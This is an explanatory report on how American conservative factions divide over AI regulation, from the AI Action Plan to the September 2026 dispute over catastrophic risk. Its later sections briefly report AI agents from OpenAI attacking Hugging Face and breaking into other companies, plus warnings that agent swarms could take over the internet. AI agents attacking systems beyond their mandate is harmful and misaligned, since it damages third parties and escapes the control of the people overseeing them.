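# How American Conservatives Divide over Advanced AI

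## Who makes up the American right on AI, and what do they disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has divided American conservatives since Donald Trump began his second term as president in January 2025. Technology investors who backed him want the United States to build AI as quickly as it can. He was also backed by blue-collar workers, churchgoers and small-government Republicans, many of whom distrust the companies building it. Members of this coalition have fought over state AI laws, sales of advanced chips to China and chatbots that talk to children. In September 2026 they began to argue openly about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Mitchell (2026) took the title of *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* from Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief White House strategist, who told her that the battle over AI regulation "dwarfs everything else". Bannon is involved in that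 battle and has reason to exaggerate its importance, but an administration official also told her that AI was among the most contentious issues the White House faced.

### The technology, and who can regulate it

Much of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can write an essay, produce computer code and hold a conversation, whereas older programs did one job each. Developers train these models by running enormous quantities of text and other data through specialised chips until the model predicts that data well. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to set a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, applies only to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to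 Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The chips sit in data centres, warehouse-like buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often need water for cooling. Data centres can raise their neighbours' power bills, which is how disputes over AI reach county boards. An essay in The American Conservative, a magazine of the nationalist and antiwar right, argues that a politics of innovation that ignores ratepayers and towns "is abstraction with venture funding".

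Congress has the widest powers. It can pass a statute that binds companies nationwide and overrides state laws on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. By December 2026 it had passed no comprehensive AI law. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, and a president generally cannot preempt state law by issuing one, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. But he can steer federal agencies. Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with his order of 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that he told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge such laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. *President Trump Issues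 Executive Order* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, places that order in a series that began with the revocation of President Joe Biden's AI order and included an AI Action Plan in July 2025. The administration also decides which chips companies may sell abroad and what kinds of AI the government buys. Courts can review the actions of both Congress and the administration.

States can pass their own AI laws unless Congress stops them. Texas, for example, has banned AI systems that produce child pornography. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader that it was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). At a Washington panel, Fiefia favored leaving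 catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety to the states (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

### The groups in Trump's coalition

The tech right, the newest group, consists of investors, founders and their political allies who joined Trump around 2024. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and former Democrat, gave millions to Trump's campaign that year, and David Sacks, another investor, directed AI policy in the White House until he left in 2026. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, also belongs to this group but doesn't share all its views. In September 2026 he endorsed a rival's call for the industry to slow down. Most of the group wants few rules on AI, and wants the same ones to apply nationwide.

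The populists put workers, families and communities ahead of large companies. Bannon is their loudest voice, through his podcast *War Room*, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is their most active member of Congress. Amy Kremer, once a leader of the Tea Party movement, has become one of the most prominent conservative voices in the AI fight, according to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* (2026). Bannon's main complaint is economic. He told Mitchell that AI is closing off the administrative and junior technical jobs in which people in their twenties learn a profession.

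Social and religious conservatives start from a concern for the family, and many also start from the belief that God made human beings in his image. Michael Toscano, who runs the technology programme at the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, objects that the industry treats AI as fragile and in need of protection, when he thinks family life is fragile and AI is not. Brad Littlejohn advises the Alliance for a Better Future, a socially conservative group that works on AI policy. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator and former school counsellor, campaigned in 2025 to stop the federal government from overriding her state's child-protection laws.

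Business Republicans are the party's ordinary elected officials, who favor growth and are wary of regulation in general. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas is the best known of those who have taken up AI. Representative Jay Obernolte of California has worked on AI legislation with a Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes their first effort, a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. They then worked on the FRONTIER Act.

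China hawks judge AI policy mainly by whether it strengthens the United States against China. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has pressed the administration over chip licences. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, wants to hold technology companies to account without regulating them so heavily that China wins. Hawley is a hawk as well as a populist, and has introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports of it to China.

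Free-market libertarians, such as James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, oppose most regulation on principle. Thierer warned in the institute's *Maga vs AI* of a "vocal and growing group of conservatives" who are suspicious of technological innovation itself. But a libertarian can dislike federal commands to the states even more than regulation. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, the best-known libertarian in the Senate, was among the Republicans who opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill in July 2025.

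Nobody has measured the size of these groups well. Tim Estes, whose company uses AI to make the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the populist, pro-family and national-security wings together make up over 80 per cent of Trump's base, but he offered no survey and takes a side in the dispute. Bannon, who is on the same side, conceded that the faction that wants to accelerate AI is on paper "by far the strongest" because of its foothold in the White House.

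Conservatives also disagree about whether these groups can remain allies. In February 2025 Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen's firm, proposed a "tech–family alliance" in which technology would make it easier to work from home and cheaper to educate children. An essay that year in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, traced the idea to Frank Meyer, who argued in the 1960s that libertarians and traditionalists belonged together because they shared an enemy in communism and collectivist liberalism. The essay names progressivism as today's shared enemy, with technologists supplying growth and talent and populists supplying votes. The New Atlantis' *The Tech–Trad Alliance*, which declared Boyle's project over in 2026, argues that the break was inevitable because traditionalists see a person as a finite creature who belongs to one family and one place, while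 AI's promoters promise to remove those limits. Meyer's approach also requires a shared enemy, which has become harder to find on AI. In September 2026, Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders headlined the same "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington.

### Three camps, and two issues that cut across them

*How AI Is Splitting the Right*, published in The American Conservative in August 2026, gives a simpler classification. Its first camp, the "Skeptics", comes mostly from the religious and populist right and sees more danger than opportunity in rapid AI development. It includes Hawley and two governors with more conventional reputations, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Spencer Cox of Utah. They fear job losses like those from the factory closures that followed globalisation, and favour limits on minors' access to chatbots or on the construction of data centres. The essay describes them as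 vague about how to help displaced workers, since most remedies fit poorly with Republican economics.

The opposing camp is the techno-optimists, who include Sacks, Andreessen and Dean Ball, a former Trump official who now works for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They expect cures for disease and much faster growth, and they tend to treat the interests of America's leading AI companies as the national interest. According to the essay, this camp is the smallest but the most influential, because of its money and its positions in government.

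The third camp is the largest and includes most elected Republicans. Its members are pro-business and usually side with the optimists, but few of them know much about AI policy or hold firm views on it, and they will make minor concessions. For instance, they ask data centre operators to pay more for power or generate their own, but decline to restrict building. Cruz is the essay's example of someone who reached a middle position by thinking the issue through.

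This is one journalist's sketch, which he calls a heuristic. It improves on accounts that divide the right into tech and populist camps because it includes the lawmakers who will decide most votes. Their views were soon tested when Trump called AI risk a "HOAX" in mid-September. Within days, more than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the broadcaster MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Their statements are some evidence of their views but don't commit them to a vote. Staff at The American Conservative are also split. In the magazine's *The Left Is Right About AI*, a senior editor acknowledged that his worries put him at odds with its executive director.

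Public ownership, in which the government would take shares in AI companies, is one of two issues that do not follow the division between the wary and optimistic camps. According to the essay, both camps include supporters and opponents. A wary populist may want the public to share in the profits, or may fear a merger of state and corporate power. An optimist may welcome government support but still consider public ownership socialist.

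The right is also divided over selling advanced chips to China. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, favoured such sales. Although both are friendly to AI, the Hudson Institute and the American Enterprise Institute sided with Hawley in opposing them.

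### Five questions

Conservatives differ over how fast to build AI, how to beat China, how to protect children, whom to trust, and whether AI could escape human control. A conservative's position on one of these questions does not determine their position on the others. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" and rejected the moratorium in the same letter. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee speaks of "tremendous benefits" from AI but led the amendment that killed the moratorium.

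The disagreement over speed is largely about whether earlier inventions are a good guide to AI. Optimists point out that people also panicked about the printing press and the telegraph. *Tech Policy's Libertarian Hangover*, a populist piece in Commonplace, mocks optimists for citing Socrates' warning against writing, and argues that his real point was that every technology has drawbacks that someone should assess first. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* (2026) argues that conservatives have always made exceptions to free markets for the sake of families, wages and national security.

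Nearly everyone on the right wants to beat China, but they disagree about what that means. City Journal's essayist argues that conservatives who crush AI at home hand victory to the Chinese Communist Party. The New Atlantis objects that the "AI race," unlike the race to the moon, has no finish line, so it can always be used to justify more spending. The hawks are most concerned with what to withhold from Beijing.

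Conservatives agree on the goal of protecting children from AI but disagree about how to do it. Paxton says that "we don't beta-test on our kids", and even the FRONTIER Act would leave state protections for minors in place. They also disagree about how much of the danger is real. When the first lawsuit was filed over the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot, Pethokoukis dismissed it as another technology panic, according to a hostile account in Commonplace.

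Conservatives who otherwise sound alike distrust different groups. Bannon asked in an interview with Blaze Media whether "the tech bros" or the American people would run the country. Some Republicans still resent the executives who removed Trump from their platforms. Others distrust Washington. Brandon Guffey, a South Carolina legislator quoted in The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026), opposes overregulation but denies that the federal government has the right to take away his power to protect his constituents. City Journal's essayist worries more about progressive "AI ethicists" who would build their politics into the models.

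The last question concerns loss of control, the fear that AI systems will pursue aims that people can no longer correct or stop. It became urgent on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026) quotes his claim that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". At a debate in Dallas the next evening, Bannon's associate Joe Allen faced the investor Joe Lonsdale and told a hard-right audience that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants" that had already broken into other companies (Smith 2026, *AI loses a Dallas debate*). He was alluding to real incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their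 own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Trump dismissed such warnings five days later. The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* called it reckless to wave them away, while granting that a company preparing to list on the stock market deserves scrutiny when it makes them.

### Two kinds of sceptic

"Sceptic" has two nearly opposite meanings in this debate. In The American Conservative's typology, a sceptic distrusts AI. Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, also uses the word this way, describing an "AI-skeptic movement" that includes people who fear human extinction. In arguments about catastrophe, a sceptic doubts that it will happen, and many such sceptics are enthusiastic about AI. Roger McNamee, an investor whom Woolf interviewed, is a sceptic in both senses. He deeply distrusts the industry, and he thinks that software which applies statistics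 to stored data cannot threaten human existence, except perhaps by putting everyone out of work.

In this report, a risk sceptic doubts that AI threatens catastrophe, an accelerationist wants AI developed as fast as possible under few rules, and an AI-wary conservative distrusts AI or its makers, whether or not they fear catastrophe. Trump is a risk sceptic, based on his September posts. Bannon and Hawley are AI-wary.

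### Timeline, January 2025 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs an order to remove barriers to AI and drops Biden's policy | White House |
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to strike the moratorium | Broadband Breakfast |
| July 2025 | The administration publishes its AI Action Plan | Mayer Brown |
| December 2025 | The administration agrees to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers | Lau and colleagues |
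| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs his order against state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House proposes a single national standard for AI | Broadband Breakfast |
| 8 September 2026 | Coxon resigns from Anthropic | *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* |
| 14 September 2026 | Trump rejects AI "guardrails" and calls AI risk a hoax | The American Conservative |
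| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 23 November 2026 | Huang, who resigned on 12 November, is back at Nvidia after Trump lobbies its board | Lau and colleagues |

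## Why do some conservatives want AI built faster and regulated less?

Accelerationists on the right believe that AI will bring faster growth, new cures and a stronger military, that rules written before AI's harms are known will do more damage than they prevent, and that the country with the largest AI industry will set the standards other countries have to use. They conclude that Washington should make it easier for companies to build AI. Many Republicans who reject that conclusion accept the first claim, as Blackburn does when she speaks of AI's benefits, so the dispute within the party is mostly about the other two. Accelerationists also disagree about how Washington should help. Some want federal land, power and contracts for AI companies, and others want the government to do less of everything.

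### Andreessen and the cost of delay

Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, before he backed Trump. It opens with "We are being lied to", and 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* quotes the claims he calls lies: that technology takes jobs, lowers wages, corrupts children and threatens the future. Andreessen responds largely by arguing that free markets lift people out of poverty and that markets and innovation together make a "techno-capital machine" that spirals upward forever. Fortune (2023) pointed out that he said almost nothing about market crashes.

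Marc Andreessen argues that any slowdown in AI would kill people, because AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He calls the deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder", in a passage reproduced in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*.

Without the word "murder", this is an argument about opportunity cost, the benefit people lose when something does not happen. Regulators do tend to neglect that cost, because the victims of a bad product are easier to identify than the patients a delayed product would have saved. But the argument supports opposing a particular rule only if the rule would have delayed the AI that saves lives. A law on what chatbots may say to twelve-year-olds, for example, does not delay a vaccine. Andreessen goes from the benefits of AI in general to a claim about "any deceleration"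 without showing that every slowdown would delay life-saving AI. 404 Media's writer similarly complained that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since most people like technology in the abstract and object to particular uses of it.

The manifesto still matters to the tech right. In January 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation about it between the firm's two founders. The manifesto also appealed to the free-market intellectuals of the older right. In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Pethokoukis told Andreessen that the manifesto confirmed the main claims of his own book, *The Conservative Futurist*.

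Later writers put numbers on the promised growth. An opinion piece, RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025), claims that AI could add $22 trillion a year to the world economy, which it compares to adding four and a half economies the size of Germany's. The actual gain will depend on what AI turns out to do well and how quickly businesses adopt it.

### Vance in Paris

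Vice President JD Vance made this argument on the administration's behalf at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He told the leaders there that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the theme of a similar conference a couple of years earlier. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he pledged that the administration would keep American AI the "gold standard" worldwide, avoid excessive regulation, keep AI free of ideological bias, and use it to create jobs.

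Comparing AI to the steam engine and Bessemer steel, Vance argued that it could bring a new industrial revolution, but not if regulation deterred innovators from taking risks. His main example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. He said smaller firms must either pay endless compliance costs or risk massive fines, and that some have found it easiest to block European users. He also suspected that large companies asking for safety rules wanted to shut out competitors.

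Vance talked as much about energy as about software. He said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and that it depended on power plants and chip factories. That let him connect AI to the industrial workers in Trump's coalition. He promised that AI would never replace human beings, and predicted that a workforce skilled in using it would attract businesses that had moved jobs abroad. His only evidence for either was his claim that most early uses of AI supplement people's work.

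Conservative admirers heard some nuance in the speech. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) quoted Vance's assurance that not all safety concerns "go out the window". Vance's later remarks on the moratorium also show that he is less committed to accelerating AI than the speech suggests. Asked about it on the comedian Theo Von's podcast in the summer of 2025, he said he "could kinda go both ways". According to City Journal, he disliked the prospect of California imposing "woke" rules on AI but thought Tennessee should be able to protect its country musicians.

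### The AI Action Plan

The administration turned these ideas into instructions for federal agencies in July 2025, with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed it with Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who was also national security adviser. Its introduction gives the clearest statement of the third premise, that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, and compares the contest with China to the space race. The plan places few duties on companies. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, classes it as applying mainly to government in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

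Under "Accelerate AI Innovation", the first of three pillars in the White House's AI Action Plan, the White House science office is to ask businesses which federal regulations hold AI back, and the budget office is to work with agencies on revising or repealing them. Agencies that fund AI should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding where state rules might make it less effective. The same passage says that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass "prudent laws", but does not explain which laws count as prudent. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is to review investigations that began under Biden and drop legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation".

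The first pillar also contains demands on AI companies. It directs the government to buy language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risk. Other directives encourage open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and fund retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI.

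The second pillar, "Build American AI Infrastructure", has the slogan "Build, Baby, Build!" The White House proposes to exempt many data centres from detailed environmental review, loosen rules under the clean air and clean water laws, and open federal land for data centres and the power plants that supply them. It also wants to stop the "premature decommissioning" of existing power plants, according to Utility Dive, an electricity trade publication.

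The third pillar of *America's AI Action Plan* concerns other countries. The headings on the plan's government web page include exporting American AI to allies, countering Chinese influence in international bodies, and enforcing controls on AI chip sales more strictly. Loeb & Loeb's *What to Know About America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's summary, notes that the plan combines these exports with tighter controls meant to keep the technology from adversaries.

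Explaining the export drive at a Senate hearing, Kratsios said the United States should sell other countries its chips, its models and the applications that run on them as one package (Senate Commerce Committee, *Sen. Budd, Commerce Committee Colleagues Highlight Need to Bolster U.S. leadership*). Otherwise, he warned, those countries will build on "adversary models, running on adversary chips". He pointed out that China had proposed a global AI body in Shanghai within days of the plan's release.

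The plan is less purely accelerationist than its slogans suggest. It acknowledges that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. It proposes a military research programme to make the systems easier to understand and control, and calls for the government to test frontier models for national security risks. The White House treats safety research as a way to get more use out of AI, so it can fund the research without regulating the companies.

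### Permissionless innovation

Libertarians had a theory of technology policy, called permissionless innovation, long before the tech right joined Trump. It holds that people should be free to build and sell a new technology without asking first, unless someone can show that it will do serious harm, and that the law should deal with other problems as they appear. The opposing precautionary principle requires inventors to show that a product is safe before releasing it. Because nobody knows at the start what a new technology will do, whoever bears the burden of proof will usually lose. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's Paris speech for rejecting the precautionary approach in favour of permissionless innovation.

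Libertarians want the government to treat AI as it treated the internet in the 1990s. Congress and Bill Clinton's administration agreed on the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and a "light-touch" framework for online commerce, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), and American companies went on to dominate the industry. The institute wants an "AI opportunity agenda" based on the same principles.

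This approach would create no new federal agency to write AI rules. Existing regulators would supervise AI within their own fields, so the regulator of medical devices would oversee medical AI. They would also run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under relaxed rules while officials watch. Senator Cruz has promised a bill to create a federal sandbox programme, and Kratsios told him he supported the idea. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, favours separate regulators because AI models differ so much. It argues that a model that reads medical scans is as different from one that writes social media posts as a power station is from an electric toaster, and that nobody would regulate power stations and toasters under one rulebook.

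That comparison works well for most uses of AI but less well for frontier models, because a single system may do both jobs and many others. If such a system has a dangerous flaw, no regulator that covers only one field is responsible for finding it.

Juan Londono, a technology policy analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes a different argument for regulatory restraint. He accepts that more powerful models will carry additional risks. But he argues that if the administration tightens its rules after each advance, it will impose even harsher ones when the next model arrives and will have no real policy. A supporter of regulation could agree that the risks will grow and conclude that the rules should therefore become stricter.

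Libertarian and free-market groups have mostly welcomed Trump's AI policy. Reason Foundation's *A look at the White House's pro-innovation artificial intelligence 'action plan'* found that the plan's deregulatory directives matched the foundation's advice. When the White House proposed a national framework in March 2026, McGarry's *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Strikes the Right Balance* (2026) praised it as an alternative to a timid view of technology "myopically obsessed with safety".

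Much of the plan, however, asks the government to do more. It recommends using several federal programmes to invest in manufacturing, including a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the president finance production for national defence. Preventing power plants from closing also means overriding their owners. The government also hires AI companies, and Google and Musk's xAI were among the firms that won federal contracts in 2025 to work on national security problems, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump's new AI plan leans heavily on Silicon Valley industry ideas*. The tech right can consistently support all this because it wants American AI to win and sees the government as a useful partner, but libertarians who want a smaller state have reason to object to much of it.

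The demand for unbiased models poses the same problem more sharply. Kratsios told senators that AI companies were so eager for federal customers that the government had "a lot of leverage" over how they built their models. City Journal's essayist, who supports the aim, warned that the policy could slow development through vague compliance burdens and might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Accelerationists usually make the same complaints about progressive regulation.

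Some elected Republicans accept deregulation but oppose subsidies. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio told a conservative audience in 2026 that "the time for tax incentives to build data centers is over" and that AI companies should produce their own power, according to WCBM's *At Townhall Live, Lawmakers Say Trump's Federal AI Framework Is Critical* (2026).

### Do AI rules slow innovation?

The second premise is a claim about costs, and its supporters have supplied few measurements. Vance cited no study in his Paris speech. The plan's section on red tape cites only executive orders and statutes in its footnotes. The section's first recommendation is to ask businesses which rules are holding them back, so the White House announced the problem before collecting the evidence. Few broad AI laws have been in force long enough to measure their effects, so both sides argue from other kinds of regulation.

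Accelerationists' favourite example is Europe, but they use it to make two different points. At the same event as Moreno, Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana blamed Europe's weak technology industry on a "36-state patchwork" of internet rules in the late 1990s, when the European Union had 15 members. Vance blamed the GDPR, a single law for the whole union. Europe may have suffered from divided rules and then from strict uniform ones, but it also had other handicaps, including the shortage of reliable power that Vance complained about in the same speech, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap is due to regulation.

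The GDPR also differs from the AI laws now under discussion. It applies to small firms too, so start-ups have to pay for compliance, whereas the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would exempt almost all of them. Vance's example is therefore a good argument against broad rules on everyone who uses AI but a weak one against rules for a handful of the largest developers.

There is also little American evidence that regulation drives AI companies offshore. A RealClearPolicy writer counted over 1,000 state AI bills in 2025 and claimed that the resulting confusion has this effect, but most bills, including Fiefia's in Utah, never become law. McGarry names California among the states with heavy-handed rules, yet most leading American AI companies are still based there. This doesn't prove that California's rules are harmless, because several are recent and companies are slow to move.

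Tech Policy Press' *Following Trump Executive Order on AI, Congress Must Act* observes that the states rushing to regulate AI are also the ones where people use it most. It accuses them of closing the door behind them, since their laws may make AI less available in places that have yet to adopt it. The pattern might also mean that regulation does little to discourage use, or that legislators act once their constituents have used AI and seen its faults. Comparing states at a single point in time cannot show which explanation is right.

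The White House's AI Action Plan suggests that some rules could speed up the use of AI. It identifies slow adoption, especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI, and gives health care as an example. It blames distrust, a complex regulatory landscape, and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Its remedy includes developing national standards for AI in particular industries. A hospital may hesitate to buy a diagnostic system because nobody has established who is liable when it fails, and a clear rule would help the seller.

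Accelerationists have a stronger case on construction. Senator Steve Daines of Montana told the Townhall audience that over ten years American generating capacity rose from about 1.3 to 1.5 terawatts, while China's rose from 1.1 to 3.5. By his figures, China added about twelve times as much. Data centres need electricity and environmental review takes time, though permits are only one reason for the difference. Someone could accept this case for the second pillar and still want strict rules on what companies do with the models they train.

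### Who gains from speed?

The race argument assumes that an early lead lasts and that everyone shares in American companies' success. The White House's worry about adversaries "free-riding on our innovation and investment" is a reason to doubt the first assumption. If China can copy American advances, faster work in American laboratories also gives China more to copy. And a lead of a few months matters far less if, as The New Atlantis objects, the race has no finish line.

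Politicians also disagree on how to tell who is ahead. Daines warned that 74 per cent of the previous year's AI patents went to Chinese applicants and 12 per cent to Americans. The government's web page for the plan calls the United States the world leader in models, chip performance and data centre construction. Both could be true, since patent counts are a poor measure of whose products people use. The claim about standards concerns adoption abroad, and Kratsios told senators that the export programme was probably one of the plan's most important actions.

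At home, the companies that already have computing power gain first. The White House admits that buying large amounts of it usually requires a long contract that most academics and many start-ups cannot afford, and proposes a financial market for computing power like those for other commodities. Accelerationists reply that regulation would entrench the same large companies, and Kratsios told senators that a patchwork of state rules favours firms with "armies of lawyers". They have a fair point about compliance costs, but it is weaker when a law exempts small firms.

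The case for building AI faster is harder to make to workers. The plan promises that AI will complement people's work and not replace it, but it also funds "rapid retraining" for people whom AI displaces. Moreno warned that unless Republicans persuade working Americans that AI will make them more productive and eventually raise their wages, "we'll lose the battle to Bernie Sanders". *MAGA Country Thriving From Tech AI Investments, But Risks Abound*, from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, summarises an opinion piece in which the institute's Paul Steidler tried to make that case to populists. He argued that the regions that support Trump are especially well placed to benefit from investment in AI.

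### The traditionalist objection

The most serious conservative objection to accelerationism would hold even if all the growth forecasts came true. City Journal's essayist writes that accelerationists sometimes talk "as if innovation itself were sufficient to sustain a civilization", but disruption can corrode the family, community and nation that give freedom its purpose. Conservatives value inherited habits partly because nobody designed them and nobody knows how to rebuild them. If that is right, permissionless innovation wrongly puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Families and towns weaken slowly, and the harm is spread over many people, so by the time anyone can prove that a technology caused it, a law passed in response may come too late.

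Accelerationists answer that growth is a conservative good. According to the same essay, ordinary conservative voters want to afford a house, a car and a holiday, and to see their children do better than they did, so populists who tear down the technology industry would hurt the families they want to protect. AI could also help traditionalists by giving children tailored lessons in classical subjects, so that parents can leave schools they distrust, and by making films cheap enough to weaken Hollywood's influence on culture. The essayist adds that technological change will continue whatever conservatives decide, and that their task is to keep adapting old institutions to it.

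This is a good reply to people who want to stop AI, but a much weaker one to people who want limits on a particular product, since a family can enjoy cheaper housing and still want a law about chatbots. The essayist accepts this point. He asks the industry to remain open to "reasonable legal guardrails" and thinks the moratorium "went too far" because it came without any plan for federal rules.

Since Democrats won Congress, some libertarians have also begun to argue about which law to pass. Ten days after the election, Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that many members want heavy regulation but need a bill that Trump will not veto. He hopes the veto threat will produce a light-touch law that addresses members' "core concerns" and leaves companies free to innovate.

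## Why do Trump and his allies dismiss warnings of catastrophe?

Vance set aside the question of danger in Paris, saying he had come to talk about opportunity. When researchers and executives at the leading AI companies raised it again publicly in September 2026, Trump called the danger a hoax. He and his allies gave four independent reasons for dismissing the warnings, though they often ran them together. They said that no catastrophe is coming, that companies warn of one to win favourable rules, that slowing down would hand the lead to China, and that existing law and a strong president are enough protection.

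### The argument of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its basic knowledge. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had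 no plan yet, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development, citing AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes his worry that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of such agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". ANI reported that he proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking international cooperation, and that he committed Anthropic to the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with him.

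*Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump, while in Ireland, blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". On Monday 14 September he posted repeatedly about AI on Truth Social. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that he compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He then telephoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

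The same day, Vance told reporters that he felt "a little bit weird" about companies begging the government to regulate them. The request seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails*. Later that week he compared Amodei and Altman to Victor Frankenstein, saying "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," according to Salon's *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026).

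David Sacks, who still co-chaired the president's science and technology council, had already made that argument at more length on X. Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026) quotes his post, in which he supported the companies' decision to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but said they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that the companies could slow themselves, and also proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the main AI companies. After Trump's post, Johnson told MS NOW that by "hoax" the president meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years".

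### Is a catastrophe coming?

Johnson's reading changes the claim substantially. Days earlier, a senior Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at roughly 10 per cent, according to Raw Story. Someone who believes that figure still expects humanity to survive. Johnson and the researcher could therefore both be right, but they would still disagree about whether a one-in-ten chance, or a much smaller one, justifies new rules.

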